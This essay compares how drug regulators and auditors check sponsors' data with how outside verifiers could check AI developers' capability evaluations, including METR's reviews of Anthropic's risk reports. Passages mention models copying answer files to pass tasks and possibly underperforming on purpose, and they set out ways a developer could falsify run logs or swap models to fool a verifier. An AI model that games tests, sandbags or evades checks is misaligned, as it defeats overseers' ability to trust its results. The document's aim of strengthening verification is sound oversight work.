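The European Commission's proposed reform of EU medicines law would require companies to submit raw data with every initial application. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the reform in December 2025, but such rules apply only after a transition period, so in 2026 European regulators could still request raw data but did not routinely receive them.

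### What regulators see and journal readers do not

The best evidence for confidential review comes from comparing regulators' files with the published literature. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and looked for the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that conveyed a positive result, and three appeared as negative.

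A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that only 51% had. The average benefit of the drugs was about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's reviews. The FDA had still approved all 12 drugs. Its standard generally calls for two convincing trials and does not require most of a sponsor's trials to succeed.

In 2022, Turner and different colleagues repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials not positive, and journals had reported seven of those 15 as negative, a much better proportion than the three of 36 in the earlier study. The gap between the effect sizes in the FDA's data and those in the journals had also narrowed.

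Recomputation explains only part of what the FDA knew. The agency's largest advantage was its list of all the trials, since 22 of the 33 hidden or misdescribed results came from trials missing from the journals. The other 11 are closer to what reanalysis catches. In those cases the FDA, unlike the journals, held the sponsor to the planned outcome and method.

Disputes over cancer drugs show how the reviewers use their own analyses. Amgen ran a trial of 345 patients meant to confirm that sotorasib, its drug for a type of lung cancer, was better than chemotherapy. In the results published in *The Lancet* in 2023, the cancer typically took 5.6 months to worsen on sotorasib and 4.5 months on chemotherapy, a statistically significant difference. But patients knew which treatment they had been assigned. Of the 174 assigned to chemotherapy, 23 never took a dose, compared with two of the 171 assigned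 to sotorasib.

FDA reviewers told an advisory committee that the difference was unreliable because of these early departures and signs that the trial's doctors had read scans in favour of the new drug. The committee agreed by ten votes to two. In December 2023 the FDA declined to grant full approval and demanded another trial, but left the drug's earlier accelerated approval in place. Anyone could have found the 23 missing patients in the journal article, but reviewers needed individual patient records to judge how much those patients and the disputed scans mattered.

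In another case, the PROpel trial found that adding olaparib to a standard treatment delayed the worsening of advanced prostate cancer in its 796 men as a whole. The FDA separated the 85 men known to carry a BRCA mutation from the other 711. Among the 85, the risk of worsening at any given time was about a quarter of that in the comparison group. Among the other men, it was about three-quarters, with no clear effect on survival. In May 2023 the FDA therefore approved the combination only for men with a BRCA mutation.

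The EU had approved the same combination in December 2022 without that restriction. European assessors had also seen subgroup results, so the difference may come from how the two regulators weighed a modest benefit rather than from raw data.

Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how often an independent recalculation would overturn a sponsor's main result. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, they asked sponsors for the patient-level data from a random sample of 62 main studies behind medicines that the EU had approved between 2017 and 2019. They received data for ten, after a median wait of 253 days. A researcher who had not seen the original reports reanalysed those ten trials, which had 23 primary outcomes between them, and reached the sponsor's conclusion every time.

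An earlier review, *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014), found much more disagreement. Of the 37 published reanalyses it collected, 13 led to a different interpretation from the original. Siebert and colleagues' sample probably understates disagreement, because sponsors who hand over their data are likely to be confident of them, while the 2014 review probably overstates it, because a reanalysis has a better chance of being published if the answer changes. The true rate is unknown, and nobody outside the companies and regulators can work it out for the other 52 trials in Siebert and colleagues' sample.

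### METR's reviews of Anthropic's research claims

No public body receives the raw records of AI evaluations in a standard form before a model goes on sale. The closest equivalent to an FDA reanalysis is a series of reviews that METR has written with Anthropic's cooperation, under agreements that gave Anthropic some control over what METR could publish. Two of the reviews deal with automated AI research.

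METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

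Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It said that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, and that others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. When METR asked about these conversations, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because it thought they had clearly been answering something else.

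METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 people, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. This is the dropout problem on a very small scale, because Anthropic filled in a missing value with the answer that supported its conclusion. Anthropic may well have read its employee correctly, but readers of the public report could not have known that it had made a judgment. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue, but left it out of an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

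Correcting the tally did little to rescue the survey. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have thought that the model had a 40% chance of being able to replace a junior colleague, and the result would have looked like unanimous reassurance. METR also objected that:

- Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form;
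- the form told staff that their answers would help the company rule out a risk level, and it introduced the key question by asking about abilities "we don't expect to see";
- 16 responses were few, and people are poor judges of what AI does for their work.

METR had good reason for the last complaint. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

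It also found that Anthropic's argument had a gap, which better survey data could not have filled. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully replace researchers, but progress could still speed up enormously, with much the same dangers, if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with the report's claim, even though it concluded that the report did not adequately support it. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. This is a sensible way to estimate a risk, but it doesn't check whether the developer had shown what it said it had. Anthropic could not have cited months of public use when it released the model. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in the original report alone.

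### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By the summer, the main question was how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and its public report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of that report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall factor was above two.

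METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The arithmetic was correct, and 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public sentence would hardly have guessed how close the company was to its own warning line, or how unsure it was which side it was on. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Park (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports METR's broader judgement that the public version had played down the evidence for acceleration. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low.

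METR published this review in November together with its assessment of how fast AI research at Anthropic was accelerating, which went beyond the company's own calculation. The main public figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The company's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, an increase in the rate by a factor of about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

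That interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choices made in the analysis. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The estimate depends on which models are included, a problem drug reviewers also face with trial populations.

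Here, as with the antidepressants, the outsider's difficulty came more from missing unpublished results than from bad arithmetic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. That argument is hard to maintain once Anthropic's internal models are included.

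METR had far more to work with than in its earlier reviews. Anthropic supplied training metrics, figures for computing power, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff, and METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. But Park reports that METR had to request material item by item and could not browse the company's data or documents. Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. In drug regulation, the FDA can reject a drug if its sponsor refuses to hand over data.

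Other METR reviews have involved much less checking. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report. They could test the report's reasoning and compare it with what Anthropic told the public, but they could not recompute results without the underlying data. Readers therefore need to know whether "reviewed by METR" means a careful reading of a document or nearly three months of data analysis.

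### What a verifier would have to be handed

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest, AL1, testers can question the model and see its answers, but receive minimal information about it. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and substantial information about the model. AL3 gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it.

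The team considers testing time separately. Some testers get no access before a release, while others get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These levels suit testers who run their own experiments. Recomputing a score that the developer has already published requires very little access to the model but a great deal of information. With AL1 access, a verifier could chat with the fictional model for weeks without learning whether it had solved 124 tasks. The verifier would need a file more like a drug submission.

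| In a drug submission | In a secret AI evaluation | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data as collected (SDTM) | Transcripts of every attempt, with the model version, settings, tokens used and error messages | See what happened on each task |
| Analysis tables (ADaM) | One row per attempt, with its score and whether it counts | Check that the total is 124 |
| Definitions and programs | Scoring code, the AI grader and its instructions, and rules for exclusions | Regrade the answers and look for mistakes |
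| Blank data-collection form | The 400 tasks, reference solutions and rubrics | Judge whether each task was solvable and fairly marked |
| Protocol and statistical plan | The plan deposited before the run, with later changes | See whether the developer did what it promised |

The scores alone would be a poor substitute for the transcripts. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also revealed many cases of cheating. If a model finds the answer file and copies it, the task is still scored as solved, and only the transcript shows the copying.

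The recomputed result may not match the original exactly, because an AI grader can give the same answer different marks on different days. The verifier and the developer would have to agree beforehand on how much variation to tolerate. The developer would also have to preserve the grader, because nobody can repeat the original marking if a newer model has replaced it.

After reproducing the 31%, the verifier could change how it counts the doubtful cases, as the FDA's reviewers do. Suppose that 100 of the 276 unsolved tasks ended because the model ran out of tokens. Counting those as failures gives 124 out of 400, or 31%. Leaving them out gives 124 out of 300, or 41%. To reach the 50% threshold, the model would have had to solve 76 of those 100 tasks when given more tokens.

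Counting incomplete cases as failures usually makes the sponsor's claim harder to prove in a drug trial, but here it helps the developer, which gains from a low score. A cautious verifier should therefore assume that the interrupted attempts might have succeeded and check whether the verdict still holds.

A developer that has kept the model can rerun the 100 tasks with twice the tokens, whereas the FDA cannot go back and have the 40 patients finish the trial. If the model now solves 40 of the tasks, the total rises to 164, or 41%, and the verdict stands by a smaller margin. If it solves 80, the total rises to 204, or 51%, and the original result was misleading. The verifier needs only AL1-style access for this check, as long as the model is the same saved version and the developer allows the larger budget.

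Such reruns are AI's main advantage over medicine at this stage. They can show that a better prompt or better tools would have doubled the score, which recalculating the old run cannot. Recalculation also cannot show whether the test measures research ability. METR faced this limit with the February survey, whose answers would still have been opinions even if they had been counted correctly.

A verifier often has to ask about what the records leave out. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 and says the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement, separate from the November assessment, in which a METR team receives "employee-like access". Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.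 Evaluators with this access may find a run that they would not have known to request.

A questionnaire or a file assembled on request, by contrast, contains what the developer chose to include, and even a skilled statistician can recompute a result from invented data without noticing anything wrong. After its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR conceded that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

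## Checking that the records are real

Recalculating a trial's results won't reveal that a doctor invented a blood pressure reading and typed it into the database. To catch this, drug regulators rely on comparisons of the database with earlier records, on checks for numbers that don't look like measurements of real people, and on reports from people who were there.

### Inside an inspection

A large trial may enrol patients at scores of hospitals and clinics, known as sites, and the FDA visits only a few of them. Its selection tool calculates each site's risk. The FDA lists the tool's inputs as the number of patients, the site's results for the drug, complaints, serious side effects, departures from the protocol, and the time since the last inspection. Staff then consider factors the tool doesn't capture, such as how far one site shifts the result of the whole trial. Participants in the EMA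 raw-data pilot expected patient-level data to make it faster to choose which sites to inspect.

Most FDA site visits are routine checks on a pending application. The agency generally announces these up to five days ahead (Coquia 2023, *Clinical Investigator Site Inspections*). For-cause inspections follow a complaint or a suspected violation and are generally unannounced, except abroad.

The inspectors first ask the doctor in charge how the site recruited its patients and what went wrong during the trial. They tour the examination rooms, the laboratory and the drug store. Then they compare the site's original records with the data the sponsor submitted, a step called source data verification. For the patient described earlier, whose blood pressure fell from 152 to 139 before dizziness made them quit, an inspector would look for the visit sheets with both readings, a signed consent form,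 a note about the dizziness, and a record of the tablets handed out. Someone who had invented this patient would have had to forge all of these records and make them agree with each other.

Interviews can expose fraud that isn't apparent from the records. In *Investigating possible fraudulent activity at a research site* (2015), Knott, Henderson and colleagues advise auditors who suspect fraud to visit promptly without revealing their concerns, and to question staff one at a time. One auditor asks open questions while the other takes notes as a witness. Separate interviews can help because staff who agreed on a false reading may give different accounts of who took it.

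At the end of the inspection, the inspectors list possible violations, and the doctor has 15 business days to respond in writing. The FDA then classifies the inspection as "no action indicated", "voluntary action indicated" (real faults, but below the threshold for regulatory action) or "official action indicated". The Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) reports that these outcomes made up 40%, 56% and 3% of 302 US inspections in 1997. It puts scientific misconduct at 1% to 3% of inspections a year. The FDA doesn't choose sites at random, so this rate can't be used to infer how common misconduct is at other sites.

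Sponsors also send their own monitors to trial sites, but sponsors have not always told the FDA what they knew. The FDA reviewed six doctors guilty of serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. According to the Institute of Medicine, sponsors had excluded these doctors' data, but none had reported the doctors to the FDA.

Routine inspections can miss fraud for years. An FDA agent had inspected Cetero Research's Houston laboratory many times over a decade. He returned in May 2010 to investigate a former employee's claim that the company had manipulated test data. The FDA announced in 2011 that years of the company's studies were potentially worthless, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

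### Numbers that look invented

People who make up data tend to get the variation wrong, either by copying one patient's results to another or by producing values that cluster too closely around the answer they want. At Panexcell, a laboratory in Mumbai, inspectors found exceptionally similar samples from different patients, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*. The FDA found nearly identical results from skin donors in different studies at Raptim, another contract laboratory, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS.

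An absence of events can be just as suspicious. *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* (Terré, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a flu vaccine trial in which about 24% of the children developed a flu-like illness. One site had vaccinated 152 children and reported no illness. If every child had the same independent risk, the chance of this was about 2 in a billion billion. That rules out luck, but it doesn't prove fabrication, because a site that did not record illnesses would also have reported none. Inspectors can use a statistical test to choose which sites to visit, but they still have to find out what happened there.

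### Synapse Labs

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine usually has to show that the body absorbs it like the original. In a typical bioequivalence study, healthy volunteers take each version at different times, and a laboratory repeatedly measures the drug in their blood. The average ratio of drug levels between the two versions must be close to 1, and its margin of error generally has to stay between 0.80 and 1.25. Many manufacturers hire contract laboratories to run these studies, and Synapse Labs in Pune, India, was one of those laboratories.

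Spanish inspectors found critical faults at Synapse in November 2020 and November 2022, according to EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2023). A European review then covered more than 400 medicines. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) reports that about 35 had enough evidence from other sources, and that the agency's committee recommended suspending the rest, or refusing those not yet authorised. Some companies asked for a re-examination, which spared one more medicine. *Synapse Labs* also reports that the European Commission made the recommendations binding in May 2024, though countries could delay a suspension for up to two years if patients had no good alternative. EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective.

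The FDA built its own case from data that drug companies had already submitted. In a letter of June 2024, the FDA told Synapse what it had found in five studies:

- Different volunteers had almost the same rise and fall of the drug in their blood. In one pair, the levels were within 20% of each other at 13 of the 15 time points with reliable measurements.
- In one study, the ratios for the first half of the volunteers scattered normally, while those for the second half stayed at or around 1.
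- An iron product gave average ratios of 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22 in the first three groups of volunteers and 0.83 in the fourth. The study failed without the fourth group and passed with it.
- The laboratory had replaced valid measurements with results from a repeat test, which turned a failing study into a passing one.

Synapse blamed the replaced measurements on a processing error. The FDA answered that this error had affected only the samples around the peak, and none of another volunteer's samples from the same batch. Synapse also argued that it had no need to cheat, because one study still passed when recalculated without the volunteers whose data looked suspicious. The FDA rejected this argument because it did not explain the matching curves. Even a correct recalculation could not resolve the agency's doubts about the measurements themselves.

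Synapse maintained that it had followed the rules, and pointed out that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it before without detecting such problems. Those inspections were weak evidence that the data were sound, and they suggest that inspections can miss such problems. The FDA also noted that Synapse had not supplied real-time logs for every stage of the work, which might have ruled out tampering.

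The FDA eventually rejected every study Synapse had done, including those with no visible anomaly. In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), it told manufacturers to repeat the essential studies at another laboratory. The affected generics remained approved, but the agency no longer recommended that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the brand-name drug.

### Zolgensma

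Zolgensma is a gene therapy, priced at more than $2 million, for infants with a severe muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved it on 24 May 2019. On 28 June its manufacturer, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the agency that the application contained manipulated data from animal tests. The tests measured the product's potency, according to BioCentury's *FDA* (2019). Erman's *U.S. FDA says some data testing Novartis' $2 million gene therapy was manipulated* (2019) reports that the company had used the data to show that an early version of the therapy was comparable to a later one made by a different process.

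FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* adds that AveXis knew about the manipulation before the approval but did not disclose it until afterwards. Novartis (2019) described the eventual disclosure as voluntary. The FDA's reviewers had not caught the manipulation, and a visit to the hospitals in the human trials would not have revealed it, because the patients' records were not in question.

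The therapy stayed on the market. The manipulated data were a small part of the file, and the FDA judged that the evidence from patients was unaffected and still convincing. In the Synapse case, the doubtful measurements were the only evidence for treating a generic as equivalent to the original. Once a verifier finds a false record, they need to work out which conclusions depended on it.

### Findings that never reach the journals

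Doctors who read only medical journals seldom learn what inspectors found. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found 57 published trials in which an FDA inspection had uncovered serious violations, including false information in 22 of them. Three of the 78 resulting articles mentioned the problems. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so the researchers had time to report the violations.

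Some of the omissions were serious. None of the articles on a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban disclosed that eight of 16 inspections had received the FDA's worst rating, or that the agency had judged the whole study unreliable. In a trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, a site in China had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's patients, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

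Seife looked at the worst inspections, so these figures do not describe trials in general. They also leave out many bad cases, because the FDA had redacted its documents so heavily that Seife could identify only 101 of the roughly 600 trials they mentioned.

Ten years later the situation in Europe was no better. Terré and colleagues examined medicines that EMA had refused or whose makers had withdrawn their applications. They found 61 publications of inspected studies, and only one mentioned the inspectors' findings. EMA had doubted the reliability of the data in 26 cases, and none of those articles acknowledged this. Most of the 61 appeared before EMA published its assessment, which excuses the original omissions, but there were no later corrections. The team asked EMA for the full inspection reports in December 2024 and had received no answer by September 2025.

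### Run logs as source records

Hospital records are useful partly because nurses, pharmacists and laboratories write them for their own purposes. A nurse, for example, needs an accurate chart to treat the patient. In an AI evaluation, the developer's own software writes the run log, and the developer stores it and publishes the score, so the developer's position is closer to Synapse's than to a hospital's.

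A genuine log can prove what the model did on each task. If somebody has edited one, the changes may contradict details they forgot to alter. If the fictional developer marks a solved task as failed but leaves the transcript unchanged, regrading the answer exposes the edit. If somebody deletes the successful part of the transcript, a later command may refer to a file that no remaining step created. Timings can also reveal an edit. A server that produces 80 tokens a second can write only 7,200 in 90 seconds, so a log that records 40,000 in that time must be wrong.

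The warning signs that expose fabricated data from drug-testing laboratories are less reliable for AI evaluations. Identical blood curves from two volunteers suggest fabrication, but a model with its randomness turned off can give identical answers in genuine runs. An AI company could also easily use its own model to invent realistic variation. The most dangerous substitution would be to relabel a weaker model's log as the new model's. Because that log records a real run, it would pass every test of internal consistency.

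If the verifier received a digital fingerprint of each log entry during the run, it could detect later edits. The fingerprints would not reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it, so the verifier also needs other records to compare with the log.

Version-control history is the dated record of changes to the developer's code. It can show that somebody rewrote the grading instructions the day after the first run. Each entry's identifier depends on the entries before it, so altering an old entry changes all the later identifiers. But an administrator can rebuild the entire history with false dates, and only an outside copy would reveal this. The history also cannot prove that the stored code is the code that ran.

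Compute accounting records which jobs used the developer's chips and for how long. If one run of the suite takes 500 chip-hours and the records show 4,000 for the same job, the developer may have run it eight times. The verifier needs the records job by job, because 3,500 extra hours would be hard to notice in the total for a company that trains large models. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills are harder to falsify, but they show how much computing the developer bought, with little detail about how it was used.

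Staff interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down. A verifier could ask two engineers separately how many times they ran the suite and who picked the official run. Their employer pays them and may find out what they say, so their silence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Inspectors had visited Cetero for a decade without catching the problems in its records when a former employee reported them.

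An FDA inspector can move freely between such records. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that a company must by law give inspectors access to the electronic systems that hold or process its study data, with protection for trade secrets. METR had to request Anthropic's material item by item, so it could not follow a discrepancy from one system to the next.

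### Running the task again

All these records describe the past, and someone with enough access could falsify them together. Rerunning the evaluation produces new evidence while the verifier watches. If the fictional developer had altered its log to turn 204 solved tasks into 124, a new run under the same settings would come out near 204. To hide the change, the developer would have to make the model fail on tasks and at a time that the verifier chose.

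After Synapse, regulators demanded new studies rather than trying to sort the laboratory's good records from its bad ones. Bioequivalence studies are among the few medical studies that a company can readily repeat, since they need only healthy volunteers and a few blood samples.

A mismatch could come from chance or a software update, so it would not prove fraud. If the scores matched, the old log could still be fake, but that would matter much less, because readers mainly want to know what the model can do. The verifier would still need the logs to learn how many runs the developer had made, and a model that underperformed on purpose the first time might do so again.

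### Which model is answering?

A rerun is reliable only to the extent that the verifier knows which model is being run. Inspectors at a clinic can trace the drug through shipping and dosing records. But someone verifying an AI evaluation typically sends a question over a network and gets text back, and the developer could route the question to a weaker model without any visible sign.

The verifier could take a fingerprint of the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and compare it with one deposited earlier. A match would prove that the file is the right one, but to know that the server has loaded it, the verifier would have to control the machine or trust hardware that can certify what it is running.

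The model people use may differ from the one on the test machine. A developer can add instructions, tools and safety filters to the released product, compress the model to save money, or replace it soon after the test. If the model is public, the verifier can open an ordinary customer account, give the product some of the same tasks and compare the scores. A large gap would suggest that the product uses a different model from the one tested, although a small gap might come from the filters.

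That check is impossible for a model that only the developer's staff can use, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. These models matter most for automated AI research because they are the ones that could be speeding up the developer's own work. A verifier would need the company's internal usage records to establish which model the staff are using, and the company also writes and keeps those records.

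## Sampling when not everything can be checked

A verifier who read every transcript, traced every computing job and reran every task would need months and would see everything the developer wanted to keep private. Financial auditors also cannot check everything. A large company records millions of transactions a year, and its auditor examines a small fraction of them before giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

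Auditors can do this because they offer only reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts are free of material errors. If a company reports a profit of $100 million, a $20,000 mistake in travel expenses will not put off an investor, but a $10 million mistake in sales might. The auditor also sets a stricter limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

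The US standards for this work come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which also inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

### How risk sets the amount of testing

An auditor wrongly approves a set of accounts when they contain a material error, the company's own checks miss it, and the auditor's tests miss it too. Auditors call the chances of these three events inherent risk, control risk and detection risk, and multiply them:

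audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk depends on the kind of figure. Counting cash is easy, but valuing a loan that the borrower may never repay takes guesswork. Control risk depends on the company's safeguards, such as a rule that two managers must approve each payment. The auditor can assess these two risks but not change them. Detection risk depends on the auditor's own work, so after deciding how much audit risk is acceptable, the auditor can stay within that limit by testing enough.

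The sampling standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, gives an example in which the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. It splits detection risk into two parts: the risk that broad comparisons (of sales with shipments, say) miss the error, and the risk that tests of individual items miss it. Suppose the inherent risk is 100%, the company's controls would miss half of such errors, and the comparisons would miss 30%. The item tests can then have a risk of 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. If the auditor relies on neither the controls nor the comparisons, the item tests can have a risk of only 5%.

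These percentages are judgements, and the standard warns that the model leaves out some factors. An auditor who overrates a client's controls will test too little.

### Fifty-nine clean items

Suppose a share p of a company's invoices is wrong. An invoice picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n invoices picked at random are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the error rate were as high as p, it would come out clean no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

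n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, n is 58.4, so the auditor needs to check 59 invoices. For 1%, n is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers. If all 59 invoices are correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are wrong, but a sample with even one error doesn't support that conclusion.

The PCAOB uses almost the same number. Its standard suggests that an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control may accept the control after finding no failures in 60 items. Two failures would probably be too many, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%, because a control that fails exactly 5% of the time would produce two or fewer failures in about 42% of such samples.

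The same formula shows how the risk model changes the workload. The table assumes an inherent risk of 100%, an accepted audit risk of 5%, and an error rate of 5% that the auditor wants to rule out.

| Chance that the company's controls miss the error | Chance that broad comparisons miss it | Risk allowed in the item tests | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 45 |
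| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |

The formula gives a sample of 59 invoices whether the company has 50,000 or 5 million, which is why sampling saves so much work at large companies. It saves less when the collection is small. The fictional AI developer's suite has 400 tasks, so a 5% error rate would mean 20 wrongly scored ones. Each correctly scored task the verifier draws slightly raises the share of wrongly scored tasks among those left. The chance of finding no errors is therefore 380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 and so on, which drops below 5% after 55 tasks, only four fewer than the formula gives.

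To rule out a 1% error rate, or four bad tasks in the suite of 400, a verifier would have to check 211 tasks, and might as well ask for all of them.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Counting the invoices that contain errors gives a $50 error the same weight as a $500,000 one. Auditors therefore often use monetary-unit sampling, in which every dollar has the same chance of selection and the auditor examines the invoice containing each selected dollar.

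Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $6 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $300,000, or 5%. The auditor needs to sample about 60 of those 6 million dollars, so they pick a random starting point in the first $100,000 and take every 100,000th dollar from there. An invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to be selected, while one for $5,000 has a 5% chance.

Suppose one of the selected invoices, recorded at $5,000, should have been $4,000. It is overstated by 20%, and each selected dollar stands for $100,000, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $20,000. A sample of 60 is large enough only if it contains no errors, and this one raises the largest overstatement the auditor cannot rule out from $300,000 to about $335,000. The auditor therefore has to test more invoices or find other evidence, even though the projected overstatement is far below $300,000.

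Monetary-unit sampling suits a company that might exaggerate what it owns, but works badly for one that might understate amounts. If a $100,000 invoice is recorded as $1,000, its chance of selection falls from certainty to 1%, and an invoice left out of the records can't be selected at all.

### Finding what nobody recorded

To test whether recorded items exist, an auditor starts from the books and looks for evidence of each item. If the ledger lists a $40,000 sale, there should be an order, a delivery note and a payment. To test completeness, meaning that nothing is missing, the auditor has to start from something outside the ledger and check that it was recorded.

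Completeness is harder to test because a sample of the recorded items, however large, cannot include the omitted ones. The auditor first has to find another source that would contain them. In PCAOB's examples, an auditor who suspects unrecorded purchases can sample the payments the company made after the end of the year, since suppliers still have to be paid, and an auditor who suspects unrecorded sales can start from shipping documents.

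Companies that want to impress investors usually overstate sales and cash and understate debts, so auditors mainly test whether the recorded sales and cash exist and whether the list of debts is complete. The fictional developer gains from a low score and has no reason to invent solved tasks, so a verifier who confirmed that all 124 were genuine would learn almost nothing. The harmful errors would be correct answers among the 276 recorded failures, or better runs missing from the log. Sampling the failures could uncover wrongly marked answers, but finding missing runs would require a completeness test.

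### Asking the bank

Evidence that comes directly from an outsider is usually more reliable than the company's own records. Auditors therefore write to banks to ask how much of the company's money they hold, and to customers to ask how much they owe it. This is called external confirmation.

Under the current standard, PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor must choose which balances to confirm, and must send the requests and receive the replies directly so that the company cannot intercept them. A reply that comes from an unexpected address or has no signature suggests that somebody may have intercepted the request or the reply. The most reliable kind of request leaves the balance blank for the bank to fill in, although fewer recipients answer it. Asking recipients to reply only if they disagree gives much weaker evidence, because those who don't reply may not have read the letter. If no reply comes,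 the auditor has to check the balance another way, such as by viewing the account on the bank's secure website.

The standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or to check it directly at the source. The Federal Register notice (2023) describes this requirement as new, but most auditors were already doing this, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*.

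The German payments company Wirecard shows how confirmation can fail. Wirecard said that partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that much of the money it earned this way was in accounts run by a trustee. By 2020 those accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for years.

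In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank to confirm money Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. The money had since supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. During the audit of the 2019 accounts, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing its balances were false. Wirecard disclosed the problem on 18 June, admitted four days later that the money, €1.9 billion, probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

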